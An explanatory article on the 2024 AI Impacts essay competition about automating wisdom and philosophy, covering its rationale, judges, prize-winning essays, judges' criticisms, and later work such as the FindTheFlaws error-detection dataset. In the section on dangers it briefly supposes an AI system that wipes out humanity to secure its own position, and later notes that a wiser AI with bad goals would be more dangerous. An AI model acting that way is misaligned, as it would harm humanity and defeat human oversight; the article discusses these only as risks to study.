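# The 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy

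## Why the competition was held and what it asked for

The AI Impacts essay competition of 2024 offered $25,000 in prizes for writing on how artificial intelligence (AI) might come to think wisely and philosophically, and what that would take. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) announced it on 16 April in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, with a deadline three months later. Fourteen of the ninety entries won prizes.

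Cotton-Barratt, the researcher who ran the competition, writes about how the arrival of advanced AI might go well or badly. The host, AI Impacts, studies the progress of AI and its risks. In 2024 it also published a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers and a post with ten arguments that AI threatens human existence.

Cotton-Barratt also coordinated the judging. Andreas Stuhlmüller is the chief executive and a co-founder of Elicit, a company that builds AI for high-quality reasoning, starting with science. Linh Chi Nguyen works on long-term risks from AI, particularly how AI systems make decisions when the theory of rational choice is in dispute. Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had moved into work on AI risk, including the risk that AI agents cause catastrophes through philosophical mistakes. David Manley teaches philosophy at the University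 of Michigan. The announcement listed a fifth judge, the computer engineer Wei Dai, who withdrew from the formal judging because of timing.

### The argument for holding it

AI is likely to automate more and more kinds of thinking. By default, the world's direction will depend on people's choices, and people choose better when they understand the issue and have good advice. Advanced AI will also create new situations, some with very high stakes. How well people handle them will depend partly on how much careful thought people give them, but Cotton-Barratt expects that at some point it will probably depend on how good automated thinking is on unfamiliar questions, how reliable it is, and how many people have access to it.

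The argument so far supports better AI in general. The case for this particular competition also depends on the concern that AI might not master different kinds of thinking at the same pace. The organisers worried that the ability to automate clever action could outstrip the ability to automate wise action. A company or government could then carry out elaborate plans very fast, with little improvement in its ability to tell whether they were good ideas.

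The organisers therefore saw a case for differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This approach appeals to people who doubt that anyone can stop a dangerous technology but think they might change the order in which technologies arrive. Here the protective technology would be automated wisdom, and it would have to be ready before people badly needed it. The organisers thought this area might be a crucial target and that hardly anyone was paying attention to it. They also admitted they did not know exactly what they wanted to find out, which is one reason to run an open essay competition instead of commissioning research.

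The argument depends mostly on the claim about pace, for which Cotton-Barratt gave no evidence in the announcement. He said only that an AI system's capacity for wisdom might or might not keep up with its general ability. One reason to take the possibility of a lag seriously is that developers can improve a system quickly at tasks where they can check the answer, such as writing a program that has to run, whereas the errors that wisdom guards against may take years to show. The organisers left that case for entrants to make and said they would welcome further analysis of it.

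### What "wisdom" and "philosophy" meant

By wisdom the organisers meant something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". They gave the example of a plan made of clever steps, each well chosen to follow from the one before, in which the planners lose sight of their purpose and end up taking actions that conflict with the original goal. Suppose a hospital wants to treat its patients sooner. It sets a target for waiting times and ties managers' pay to the target, so the managers stop putting the slowest cases on the list. Each decision was sensible given the one before, but the sickest patients now wait longer.

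Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing when the concepts people use to think about a problem contain mistaken assumptions. Cotton-Barratt calls such a set of concepts an "ontology", a word some entrants used more strictly.

The organisers used "philosophy" to mean trying to answer a question by thinking it through when the answer cannot be observed, which is close to how academic philosophers use the word. Astronomers can observe Jupiter's moons, so how many it has is not a philosophical question. A much better candidate is whether a machine that talks about its feelings has any.

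Both definitions are loose. The definition of wisdom describes its results but not how it works, so it gives a developer very little to aim at in training. The definition of philosophy makes testing difficult, because developers usually test AI systems against answers they already have, and philosophy is defined as dealing with questions whose answers nobody can look up. One of the organisers' own sample questions suggests a possible solution, a "science of philosophy" in which researchers try AI models on new questions while holding back the true answers. That could work only for questions somebody has already settled, which may be a rather unrepresentative sample of philosophy.

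The organisers were unsure whether wisdom and philosophy are one topic, two, or more. When explaining the basic idea, they treated philosophical thinking as an important part of the thinking that helps people act wisely, because some practical errors result from philosophical mistakes.

### The dangers the organisers had in mind

Cotton-Barratt listed four kinds of trouble that progress in this area might help to avoid.

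The first item on the list is unwise human action. People sometimes do predictably unwise things that they later regret, and when the stakes are high, the regret may come too late. AI makes this worse because it creates situations so new that experience is a poor guide. For instance, a government deciding how much of its military planning to hand to AI systems would have few earlier cases to learn from. High-quality automated advice could make such errors less common if people had reason to trust it.

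People also act on philosophical views that may be wrong. The organisers' example is the consciousness and rights of AI systems. A society that wrongly decided its AI systems feel nothing might mistreat them on an enormous scale, while one that wrongly decided they have feelings might give up a lot to protect software with no interests. Good automated philosophy could deepen people's understanding before they have to make the key decisions.

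An AI agent with real power could itself act unwisely. As an extreme case, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that wipes out humanity to secure its own position and later regrets it on reflection. A wiser system might have reflected before acting.

The last danger is philosophical error by AI systems, which would matter most if those systems became far more capable than people and effectively ran the world. One example is acausal trade, the idea that two agents that cannot communicate or affect each other might still cooperate, each working out what the other would do and playing its part on that basis. Theorists of rational choice dispute whether this makes sense. An AI system could make a very large mistake by engaging in such trade if the idea is confused, or by refusing if it is sound. Understanding the problem better might lead to AI systems that are better at philosophy. It might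 also help people agree on which parts of their thinking they should not delegate to machines.

Human error and machine error need different remedies. To reduce human error, an AI system has to give good advice and people have to have good reason to trust it. The system need not be wise in any deep sense, and a tool that only lays out the arguments clearly might be enough. To reduce errors by AI systems that act on their own, those systems have to reason well. The announcement calls for both, without giving either priority.

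The organisers did not say which danger worried them most. They wrote that they could guess but would not be confident in their guesses. They did argue that the range of dangers was a reason to prioritise the area, since the same work might help with several of them and with problems nobody has yet foreseen. This is a fair argument that the subject is important, but it does not show that anyone can make progress on it, which is what the competition was going to test.

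### Two objections

In the announcement, Cotton-Barratt considers the objection that automating wisdom is just more work on AI capabilities, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would then have a reason not to do it. His answer begins with "Maybe!" and grants that wisdom is a type of capability, and that a high level of it probably requires general abilities well beyond those AI had in 2024. But he again argues that wisdom and general ability could advance separately, so work on wisdom could change the balance between them.

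The defence holds only if someone can find methods that improve wisdom more than other abilities. A method that improved all reasoning equally would leave the balance unchanged and bring dangerous systems closer. The organisers seem to have seen this, because they ask in their sample questions which kinds of training help with wisdom and philosophy, and how much they help with these compared with other types of reasoning.

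A reader argued in a comment on the announcement that a wiser AI system with bad goals would be more dangerous than a foolish one, since wisdom and concern for human beings are probably independent. The organisers conceded that wisdom might not straightforwardly make AI safer, and said they would welcome an essay on when it does and when it does not.

This second objection seriously weakens the example of the AI system that regrets wiping out humanity. The example works only if the system's values would, on reflection, have led it to stop. A simply hostile system would have nothing to regret, and skill at avoiding large-scale errors would help it succeed. The objection is much weaker against AI that advises people, although good advice can also help people with bad aims.

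### The questions, the rules and the prizes

The organisers sorted their sample questions into four groups and said the list was not exhaustive.

- Automation of wisdom: what are the traps in thinking that is smart but not wise, and could a machine detect them? How could anyone build measures of good thinking?
- Automation of philosophy: what kinds of philosophy are large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) well equipped to write, and where do they struggle? How has their progress in philosophy compared with their progress on other tasks?
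- Thinking ahead: which parts of the eventual research programme will AI be able to do in time, and what core will need humans? Might the technical problem solve itself without special effort?
- Ecosystems: which institutions should do this work? What would it take, whether proofs, audits or a track record, for voters and decision-makers to be right to trust an AI system's advice?

Of the questions listed, the one in the second group about progress over time comes closest to directly testing the organisers' main worry. If AI systems were improving at philosophy as fast as at programming, the case for special effort would be weaker.

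Entrants could submit writing of any length and format, provided they had not published it before 2024. The organisers mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words, with a summary of 100 to 200 words, but said they would also be happy to receive something like a business plan for an imaginary firm. They welcomed co-authored work and several entries from one person on different questions. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed how and how much. Of the ninety entries, the organisers thought only one was obviously just the work of an LLM. The deadline was 14 July 2024, and winners had to make their work public before they could collect the prize money.

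The judges would look for entries that dealt with an important part of the subject and contained good analysis or valuable new ideas. They also wanted clear, succinct writing with appropriate confidence, and work they would be excited to see others build on. They would judge the main prizes without knowing the authors' identities, as far as feasible.

The organisers announced prizes of $10,000 for the best entry, $5,000 for the second best, $2,000 for the best remaining entry in each of the four groups of questions, and $500 for each of four runners-up. The judges could favour people early in their careers when choosing the runners-up. After the judging, the organisers changed the prizes to fit the judges' assessments more closely, but kept the total at $25,000.

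AI Impacts published the results in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* in late October 2024, apparently on the 28th. Thane Ruthenis (2024) posted a winning essay, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, the same day. On the 31st, Chris Leong (2024) described *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* as half of a third-prize entry. Several winners had revised their work after seeing the judges' comments. Some split a submission into parts, so a few of the entries below consist of more than one essay.

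| Entry | Author | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom, amortised optimisation, and AI (three parts) | Rudolf Laine | $7,000 |
| Towards the operationalization of philosophy & wisdom | Thane Ruthenis | $6,000 |
| Two essays: An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors, and Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion | Chris Leong | $4,000 |
| Should we just be building more datasets? | Gabriel Recchia | $3,000 |
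| Designing Artificial Wisdom: The Wise Workflow Research Organization | Jordan Arel | $500 |
| Philosophy's Digital Future | Richard Yetter Chappell | $500 |
| Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future | Jimmy Alfonso Licon | $500 |
| The Web of Belief | Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg | $500 |
| Wise AI support for government decision-making | Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley | $500 |
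| Machines and moral judgement | Jacob Sparks | $500 |
| The purpose of philosophical AI will be: to orient ourselves in thinking | Maximilian Noichl | $500 |
| Cross-context deduction | Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel | $500 |
| Evolutionary perspectives on AI values | Maria Avramidou | $500 |
| Tentatively against making AIs 'wise' | Oscar Delaney | $500 |

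## Two theories of wisdom and philosophy, and an objection

The organisers' definition of wisdom left open how wise thinking works. Rudolf Laine and Thane Ruthenis, who won the two largest prizes, each proposed an answer. Laine argues that much of wisdom is reusing solutions somebody has already found. Ruthenis argues that wisdom means predicting how well one's own ways of thinking will turn out, and that philosophy is the search for new concepts. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, doubts that anyone should be building wise AI yet.

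### Wisdom as stored problem-solving

Laine starts from a distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The distinction comes from Bayesian statistics. Direct optimisation means solving a problem by searching through options when it arises. Amortised optimisation means applying a store or summary of past data and past problem-solving, so the thinking is spread over time, as an amortised cost is in accounting.

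Take chess. Let x be the position on the board, y a possible move, and R(x, y) an estimate of how good that move is. A program that optimises directly computes

f(x) = the y with the highest R(x, y)

by looking through the moves, the replies to them, and so on. Give it a faster computer and it looks further and plays better. The alternative is to train a neural network on a large collection of games, adjusting its parameters φ until its moves match the winning moves as closely as possible. From then on the program computes only

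f(x) = g(x; φ)

where g is the trained network. Nearly all the work happened in training. A player who looks up an opening in a book is also using amortised optimisation, and most of the effort was other people's.

Laine begins his case for putting wisdom on the amortised side with people's associations. They think of wisdom as slow, old, learned from elders and hard to verify, and of intelligence as quick, young, original and easier to check. One of his examples of wisdom is arrow-making among the Fuegians of southern South America, which takes 14 steps, seven tools and six materials, and which no single person invented. Another is researchers' sense of which questions are worth pursuing, which takes years to acquire. Associations like these are fairly weak evidence about what wisdom is, and Laine claims only that "a lot of" it is amortised. He leaves out the wisdom of living a fulfilling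 life and adds that a wise person need not be a good one.

Laine argues that getting large things right depends on past experience because there are too many large plans to search through in practice. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans. The planner can discard most options unexamined, but that takes a sense of what usually fails. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, uses networks trained on many games for this. Or the planner can think in larger units, as a government at war thinks about fronts and allies instead of individual divisions. But then it needs to know how those units behave, either from history or from a theory fitted to past cases.

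Laine says he does not know where skill at building such theories comes from. This gap is significant because advanced AI has few historical precedents, so planners will have to rely on theories and simulations. He thinks AI could help by making war games and similar exercises cheap.

He also describes a way AI could make large errors last longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept having to add small circles, called epicycles, to make their models fit. This was tedious and ugly, which gave them a reason to want a better theory. If an AI assistant had quietly added the circles for them, they might have kept the old theory longer.

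### How much the past will matter

If wisdom relies on stored results, rapid change should make it less useful. Laine points out that the young used to ask the old for advice, whereas parents now ask their children about technology. He built a simple model to see whether AI-driven growth could make the stored results irrelevant.

Let I be the world's current effort at direct problem-solving. The stock of usable past results, A, is the sum of all earlier effort, weighted by how relevant it still is. The ratio r = A/I indicates how much we can gain from using past results compared with thinking afresh. Only changes in r are meaningful, not its absolute size.

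Suppose effort grows at rate g and old results lose relevance at rate k. Each year the stock A gains I and loses kA. Eventually the stock grows at the same rate as effort, so gA = I − kA, and the ratio r = A/I equals 1/(g + k). With k at 5% and g at 2%, r is about 14. If AI raises g to 20%, r falls to 4.

Laine says faster growth will generally raise the importance of direct optimisation "slightly", but a fall of about 70% is not slight. His main point still holds because r does not go to zero. New thinking adds to the stock of past results, so under any steady rate of growth people and AI systems would still have a lot to gain from that stock. If g kept rising without limit, r would shrink towards zero. Laine also accepts that the model is less useful just after a very sudden jump in AI ability.

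He also tried other assumptions about growth and relevance. On the definitions he gives in words, the long-run values of r are:

| Growth of effort | Results stay relevant for ever | Relevance fades at rate k | Only the last T years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | keeps rising | 1/k | T |
| Polynomial (such as t²) | keeps rising | 1/k | T |
| Exponential at rate g | 1/g | 1/(g + k) | a constant below T |

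Laine disagrees about one cell, writing that r keeps growing when effort grows polynomially and relevance fades exponentially. But polynomial growth slows in percentage terms, so g tends to zero and r should settle at 1/k. His own explanation, that very old results count for almost nothing and the stock mostly reflects recent effort, also implies a constant r. This looks like a slip, and he may have been describing the stock, which does grow polynomially, instead of the ratio. Correcting it doesn't weaken his conclusion, since the past then comes to dominate in fewer cases.

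The balance is different for any group smaller than the whole world. A country with 1% of the world's problem-solving effort can use most of the world's results, so if r is 4 for the world, it is 400 for that country. That is a good reason to copy other countries' central banks instead of inventing one. Laine suspects AI will also change who makes discoveries. Large organisations are bad at thinking as one because people can exchange only so much information, so small groups do much of the original work. AI systems that improve with scale might let the largest companies out-think start-ups.

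Beren, who wrote the Conjecture post, has since returned to the question in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), and expects amortised optimisation to dominate more and more. If everything a civilisation has worked out forms a ball, new thinking happens at the surface and stored answers fill the inside. As the ball grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area. This matches the table's cell for polynomial growth and no loss of relevance, because a ball of radius t has a volume-to-surface ratio of t/3, which rises without limit as t grows.

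But Beren also says that stored knowledge decays and needs upkeep. Any constant rate of decay puts a ceiling on r. Better technology may slow the decay, as Beren expects, but in Laine's formula slower decay does little to offset rapid growth. With g at 20%, cutting k from 5% to zero raises r only from 4 to 5. So which way the balance moves depends mostly on how long very fast growth lasts. Beren assumes a future with many AI minds that exchange information easily, and calls the argument speculative.

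### Trusting judgements that nobody can explain

Laine's hardest case is cassava, a root that is poisonous unless very carefully prepared. A quicker method prevents the immediate symptoms but leaves enough poison to make people ill years later. People who stick to the slow method may do so only because everyone always has. Laine is inclined to defend them. If the people around them who follow tradition most closely tend to do best, following it is ordinary induction, and it seems too much to ask that they also understand the philosophy of induction.

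David Manley, one of the judges, disagreed in the comments that AI Impacts published with the results. Manley argued that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise, and that you can't tell when from the fact that it is inherited. An arrow-maker uses tradition wisely if they know that generations have refined the design and that a fresh attempt would probably be worse, but not if they copy it out of superstition, even if the arrows fly. Some practices also survive only because they spread easily. Manley thought the difference between wise and unwise judgements has more to do with legible reasoning, whose steps another person can follow and check.

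Manley uses "wise" as a term of praise, a use with a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), thinkers as different as Boethius, Avicenna and Maimonides held wisdom to be the highest good of the intellect. A habit that helps only by chance hardly deserves that description.

Manley was commenting on a draft that made a bolder claim. In the published version, Laine calls people wise if they are good at using the products of past optimisation, and he lists conditions for relying on those products, such as that they are still relevant. This answers part of the objection but is also a large concession, because the skill now lies in judging which inherited results to trust, and amortised optimisation mainly supplies the material. Bradford Saad, another judge, was more persuaded and thought the distinction explained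 much of the contrast between intelligence and wisdom.

Oscar Delaney (2024), in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, accepts something close to Laine's view but draws the opposite practical conclusion. Delaney thinks the organisers' definition makes wisdom almost the same as good thinking, and proposes "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics" instead. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify. AlphaGo's network outputs a preferred move without a reason for it, and people who explain their hunches often make up the reasons afterwards.

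Early advanced AI might have better intuitions than people but not be reliable enough for anyone to take its word. Delaney would therefore rather build a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of shared moral intuitions in steps people can check, than a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody can verify. People would keep supplying the moral intuitions, and might hand over more to AI once they had very good grounds to trust it.

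Linh Chi Nguyen, a third judge, liked the challenge but thought Delaney should have asked what the organisers found appealing about wisdom, and whether some related property was worth promoting. This seems right, because the organisers wanted fewer large-scale errors, which an AI system that reasons legibly could provide. Delaney admits to arguably moving the goalposts, and the essay is best read as advice about which kind of wisdom to build first.

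That advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Delaney notes that AlphaGo's search would be unmanageable without the network's intuitions about which moves to consider. A legible reasoner presumably needs similar intuitions, because it has to decide which arguments to pursue before it can write any of them down. People can check the steps it shows them much more easily than they can check what it never considered.

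### Philosophy as the search for new concepts

Ruthenis wants a definition of philosophy precise enough for people to tell whether an attempt at philosophy has succeeded. The definition centers on ontology, here meaning a compact set of concepts that divides a domain into parts people can study separately. Chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics has agents, resources and trades. A good ontology is much simpler than a full description, predicts fairly accurately, and works across the whole domain. The theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, did not work across its whole domain. Some materials lose weight when they burn but metals gain it, so phlogiston had to have negative weight in metals.

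On this account, philosophy is the attempt to find an ontology for reality as a whole. This would explain why the areas where philosophy succeeds seem to stop counting as philosophy. Physics began as natural philosophy, but once people had the right concepts, physicists could do their work without thinking about economics or the mind.

For the formal version Ruthenis borrows from John Wentworth, a researcher who studies why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. Let L1, L2 and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and H a proposed higher-level description. H is a good candidate if, for each detail Li,

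P(Li | the other L, H) ≈ P(Li | H)

In words, once you know H, the other details tell you almost nothing more about Li.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and each is equally likely. Before any tosses, the chance of heads is 0.5. One head suggests that the coin favours heads and raises the chance of another to 0.82. But if you know that the bias is 0.9, the chance of heads is 0.9 whatever came before. The bias is H. It captures everything the tosses have in common, so once you know it, you can treat each toss separately.

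The condition is too weak by itself. A complete list of the tosses would also satisfy it, since the list leaves nothing to learn, so the requirement that H be compact has to rule the list out. The condition also provides no method for finding H. Ruthenis contrasts finding it with reasoning that uses concepts people already have, such as working out how a flaw in one reactor might affect nuclear policy around the world. The essay suggests that the search for new concepts involves trial and error guided by heuristics that nobody has identified. An engineer trying to automate philosophy would need those heuristics.

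Manley and Saad both thought the theory described one thing philosophers do, not philosophy as a whole. Physicists who ask whether strings are among the basic constituents of matter are also choosing an ontology. Manley distinguishes physics from the philosophy of physics by whether evidence could in principle settle the question, which is close to the organisers' own definition. Ruthenis grants that scientists search for ontologies too, but reserves "philosophy" for the most general cases. Manley's distinction seems to fit the examples better than one based on generality.

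Manley also raised a technical problem. A tree might have exactly 10,000 leaves or exactly 10,001, but not both. If these are two of the details, learning that one is true reduces the probability of the other to zero, even though each is possible given only that the thing is a tree, so the condition fails. The published essay seems to avoid this problem because its details can be facts about different trees. Once you know what trees are like in general, knowing the number of leaves on one does little to help you predict the number on another.

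The complaints about scholarship are harder to answer. Nguyen found that the draft made many claims without arguing for them, and wished it had engaged with existing literature. Saad thought the draft theorised about philosophy without showing deep familiarity with the subject, and recognised many of its ideas from Rationalist writing, the work of an online community centred on the forum LessWrong. Both still thought the essay deserved attention, as long as people read it critically.

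### Wisdom as predicting one's own mistakes

The essay's account of wisdom is easier to test against everyday life. For example, it is one in the morning, you have an early appointment, and you are deciding whether to read one more chapter. Going to bed at a quarter past one will hardly make a difference, so you read on. The same reasoning applies after each chapter, and eventually it is 6:40. A week later you face the same choice. The argument for one more chapter is as good as it was, but a wise person remembers where it led last time and goes to sleep.

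An ordinary planning rule works backwards from a result Y to an action X that would bring it about, which Ruthenis writes as Y → X. Wisdom means taking the rule itself as input and predicting what will actually happen to someone who relies on it, written as (Y → X) → Y. This covers moral cases too. If doctors generally reasoned that they should kill one healthy patient to save five with his organs, people would stop going to hospital, an effect that is missed by counting only the four lives apparently gained. Ruthenis is less confident about the corresponding formula for beliefs.

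Ruthenis agrees with Laine that much of this wisdom reaches people as custom or instinct, but thinks that with enough effort somebody could also work it out from scratch. Manley considered this an improvement on Laine's theory. It helps explain why GPT-1, an early language model that worked almost entirely by amortised optimisation, was not wise, and why a person can reach a wise conclusion that no tradition contains.

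Ruthenis expects very capable AI systems to become wise and good at philosophy without special effort, because both are useful for almost any goal. But this would not protect people from their own mistakes. If its owner told it to earn as much money as possible by any means, such a system might think very carefully about how to do it and never ask whether a wiser owner would have given the order. Engineers could design it to raise such questions, but they would first need some philosophical competence to see why this mattered.

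### The claims about language models

Laine and Ruthenis were both pessimistic in 2024 about LLMs as a source of new concepts. Laine observed that, although many people used LLMs, nobody had credited one with the main idea behind even a decent research paper. Ruthenis went further and argued that LLMs contain a vast store of ready-made concepts but cannot derive new ones.

Laine's observation is out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs write and revise programs, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

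Whether this refutes Ruthenis depends on what the discovery required. People had already stated the problem in their own concepts and decided what would count as an improvement. The LLMs proposed changes to a program, and AlphaEvolve kept the versions that scored best. That might take only a lot of trial and error and many learned heuristics, which Ruthenis agrees LLMs can have. Even a proof of a famous open problem might use only existing ideas.

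By the essay's standard, a good ontology works across a whole domain. A better test would therefore be whether mathematicians go on to use concepts from AI-written mathematics for other problems, which a correct result alone does not show.

Still, Ruthenis's prediction has held up poorly, even if the definition is right. Ruthenis expected systems without new concepts to be limited to things like graduate-level essays and formulaic engineering projects. Either AlphaEvolve found a new concept, or a system can improve on a famous mathematical method without one, in which case the ability to form new concepts matters less than Ruthenis thought.

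Laine was more accurate about where progress would come. He expected LLMs to add most where the quality of work is easy to judge, as in mathematics, and less in business decisions and philosophy. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score each attempt, and nobody has a comparable check for a theory of consciousness.

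## Proposals for building wise or philosophical AI

Without a way to check for wisdom, it is also hard to train a model to be wise, so Chris Leong and Gabriel Recchia, who won the third and fourth prizes, looked for something easier to check. Leong would train a model to say what particular wise people would say, and Recchia would train one to find mistakes in arguments. The nine runners-up discussed below propose projects ranging from tools for human philosophers to machines that would do philosophy themselves.

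### Four ways to train a wise adviser

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compares four methods and describes the ratings as "hot-takes".

Leong's preferred approach is imitation learning, which trains an AI to reproduce the behaviour of chosen people. A developer would start with an ordinary LLM and train it further on serious writing and conversation, then on material from everyone the developer considers wise. Finally, the developer would make a separate version for each of these people. Someone with a hard decision could then consult several simulated advisers and have them argue with each other.

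The method's main strength is that people can test it without waiting to see how the advice turns out. If the person being modeled is alive, they can ask that person whether he or she would have given the same advice. For a dead person, the developer can withhold some writings from the model and check how well it predicts them.

The main weakness is the supply of data, since the wisest people may refuse to take part and the dead can't answer new questions. This is a serious problem because the organisers cared most about unfamiliar situations, where a person's past writings are least helpful. A simulation of Marcus Aurelius, for example, would have to extrapolate his views on AI. Leong's best remedy is to work with living people and ask them the questions whose answers the model predicts with least confidence.

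The developer also has to choose the right people to imitate, since imitating an unwise person accurately would not make the AI wise. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective but argues that the other methods involve similar choices, which are less visible and so harder to criticise than a list of names.

In the direct approach, people write examples of wise advice and rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to score well. Companies already train AI systems this way, so it is practical and powerful. But raters may prefer advice that only sounds wise, and the model will learn to produce it. People who ask for advice also tend to reveal the answer they want. Someone who asks whether it is finally time to stand up to their brother will probably rate a yes higher.

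The principled approach is to work out what wisdom is and build an AI system that gives advice on that basis. A complete theory would produce consistent advice and might work in new situations. Leong doubts that researchers could complete one even in fifty years, because they would probably need several theories, each revealing what the last had missed. The judges' objections to Laine's and Ruthenis's theories suggest that Leong is right. In a comment on the results from AI Impacts, Leong credited Anton Kalabukhov with pointing out that a few core principles might be enough for a first system, which could then improve its own wisdom.

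The last method, which Leong calls the scattergun approach, gives people sayings, principles and anecdotes from a fixed collection. The model learns from users' ratings which ones to offer. It can't write anything of its own, so it has fewer ways to manipulate people. But it also gives them little help in applying what they read. Someone thinking of changing careers might get both "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost".

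Linh Chi Nguyen thought this comparison was more valuable than Leong's case for imitation, which took up more of the original entry and did not convince Nguyen. Bradford Saad nominated the entry for a top prize and wanted to see more work that compares rival methods in this way.

### The wisdom explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI systems would be better at making the next. Leong suggests that AI companies should perhaps aim instead for a "wisdom explosion", in which wise AI helps to make wiser AI. People could be part of the process. For example, a group of organisations might ask its AI advisers how to train better advisers, then ask the new advisers the same question.

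Leong thinks this could work because wisdom makes it easier to become wiser. A wise person is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. The group might not need to be very wise at the start, and the process could stop at some point as long as it had passed the human level.

It might also be safer than an intelligence explosion. Some very wise people are not exceptionally clever, so fairly weak models might be enough. Leong argues that reckless people are less likely to want wisdom and would be worse at producing it, because their own judgement is part of the process. If they succeeded anyway, they might realise that they had been foolish.

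The weakest step is the assumption that the group could tell whether its new advisers were wiser than the old ones. Leong concedes that intelligence is much easier to train, because developers can use problems with known solutions, and says that training wisdom would just take more care. But however careful developers were, they would still lack known solutions to train on. By Leong's own account, confirming that something is wise usually takes many different situations over a long time. If the group waits for this evidence in every round, progress will be too slow to count as an explosion. Otherwise, it has to judge the new advisers by its current standards. A group with a mistaken idea of wisdom could then pick advisers who share the mistake, and become more confident with every round.

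Even real improvements might not add up to much. If each round brings half as much improvement as the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first improvement, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. If each round brings 90% as much, the limit is ten times the first. Leong's argument gives no reason to expect one rate rather than the other.

The safety argument also has problems. A ruthless company wants to avoid large mistakes too, so it may value wisdom in the organisers' sense as much as anyone. Leong also admits that OpenAI's o1, a model that does better by using more computing power on each question, made it less likely that weak models would be enough.

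Leong has since led a project on wise AI advisers at AI Safety Camp, which brings teams together for AI safety research, and started Wise AI Wednesdays, a series of posts on LessWrong. Leong still thinks imitation is promising but now wants people to explore many approaches, with theoretical and practical work alongside each other. Leong also puts more effort into attracting people to the field, partly because funders turned out to be more interested than expected.

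### Datasets of mistakes

In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia (2024) makes the more modest proposal of collecting examples for fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of material. General methods that use a lot of computing power have mostly beaten AI systems built around experts' specialised tricks. But Recchia points out that a general method combined with some specialised work, which here would be collecting the examples, usually does better than the general method alone, at least for a while.

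Recchia wants examples of skills that help to prevent large errors:

- Finding false statements and faulty steps.
- Recognising arguments that mislead people without saying anything false, for instance by leaving out inconvenient facts.
- Noticing that something has gone wrong without knowing where. If you solve 3x + 4 = 19 and get x = 6, putting 6 back into the equation gives 22, so you must have made a mistake.
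- Seeing the harmful side effects of a plan. Recchia imagines a business plan that includes buying a certain amount of a rare mineral. This sounds reasonable until you learn that it is most of the world's supply and that some cancer treatments depend on it.
- Breaking a large task into smaller ones.

For the third skill, researchers could ask an LLM to add subtle errors to sound arguments and keep the cases where the LLM then accepts the flawed argument. They would look for checks that reveal something is wrong, such as substituting a solution back into the original equation, and train the model on examples of using them. The examples would have to include sound arguments, so that the model did not learn to find errors where there are none.

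Recchia mainly aims to support scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check AI work they could not easily judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Debate works only if the debaters can find real faults in each other's arguments and the judge can recognise them. Recchia's datasets could help train and test these skills.

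Nguyen thought Recchia explained well where extra training data helps, but objected that the essay never examined whether wisdom is such a case. Recchia's examples strengthen the objection because they are narrow tasks, such as predicting how climate change will affect rainfall in a particular ecosystem. Someone could realistically collect enough material to cover a task like that, but it is much harder to see what material would cover wisdom.

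The published essay treats this as an empirical question. Researchers could train a model on errors from several fields and test it on a field left out of its training. Recchia accepts that a model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics but stay poor at finding them in philosophy or economics.

Recchia also considers whether the datasets could make AI more dangerous, since a hostile system could use the same skills. Recchia replies that this kind of training would mostly bring out abilities the models already have. Recchia would worry more if a dataset greatly improved a model's general ability to plan.

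Recchia, Mangat and colleagues have since published a collection of this kind, *FindTheFlaws* (2026). It has 2,432 solutions and arguments that experts considered reliable enough to use, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Some are correct and some are flawed, and experts usually marked or described the flaw.

The team tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to decide whether a piece of reasoning was flawed and, if it was, identify the error. Another LLM judged whether the model had found the same error as the expert. The team admits that this method could favour certain styles of explanation. The table gives the percentage of errors that the best model identified, with a comparison score for each kind of material.

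| Material | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority vote of three clinicians |
| US law | 81.9% | 58.7% | Human experts |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
| Arguments about computer programs | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
| Arguments about programs with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |
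| Science | 69.1% | 78.5% | OpenAI's o3, shown a correct solution |
| Mathematics | 87.4% | 90.5% | OpenAI's o3, shown a correct solution |

The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. This is worrying for anyone who wants AI to check advice, because the same faulty reasoning may give the wrong answer in another case. But the human experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so some of the models' apparent failures may be reasonable differences of opinion. The large lead over the clinician on medical questions should also be treated with some caution, because several clinicians working together might have done better.

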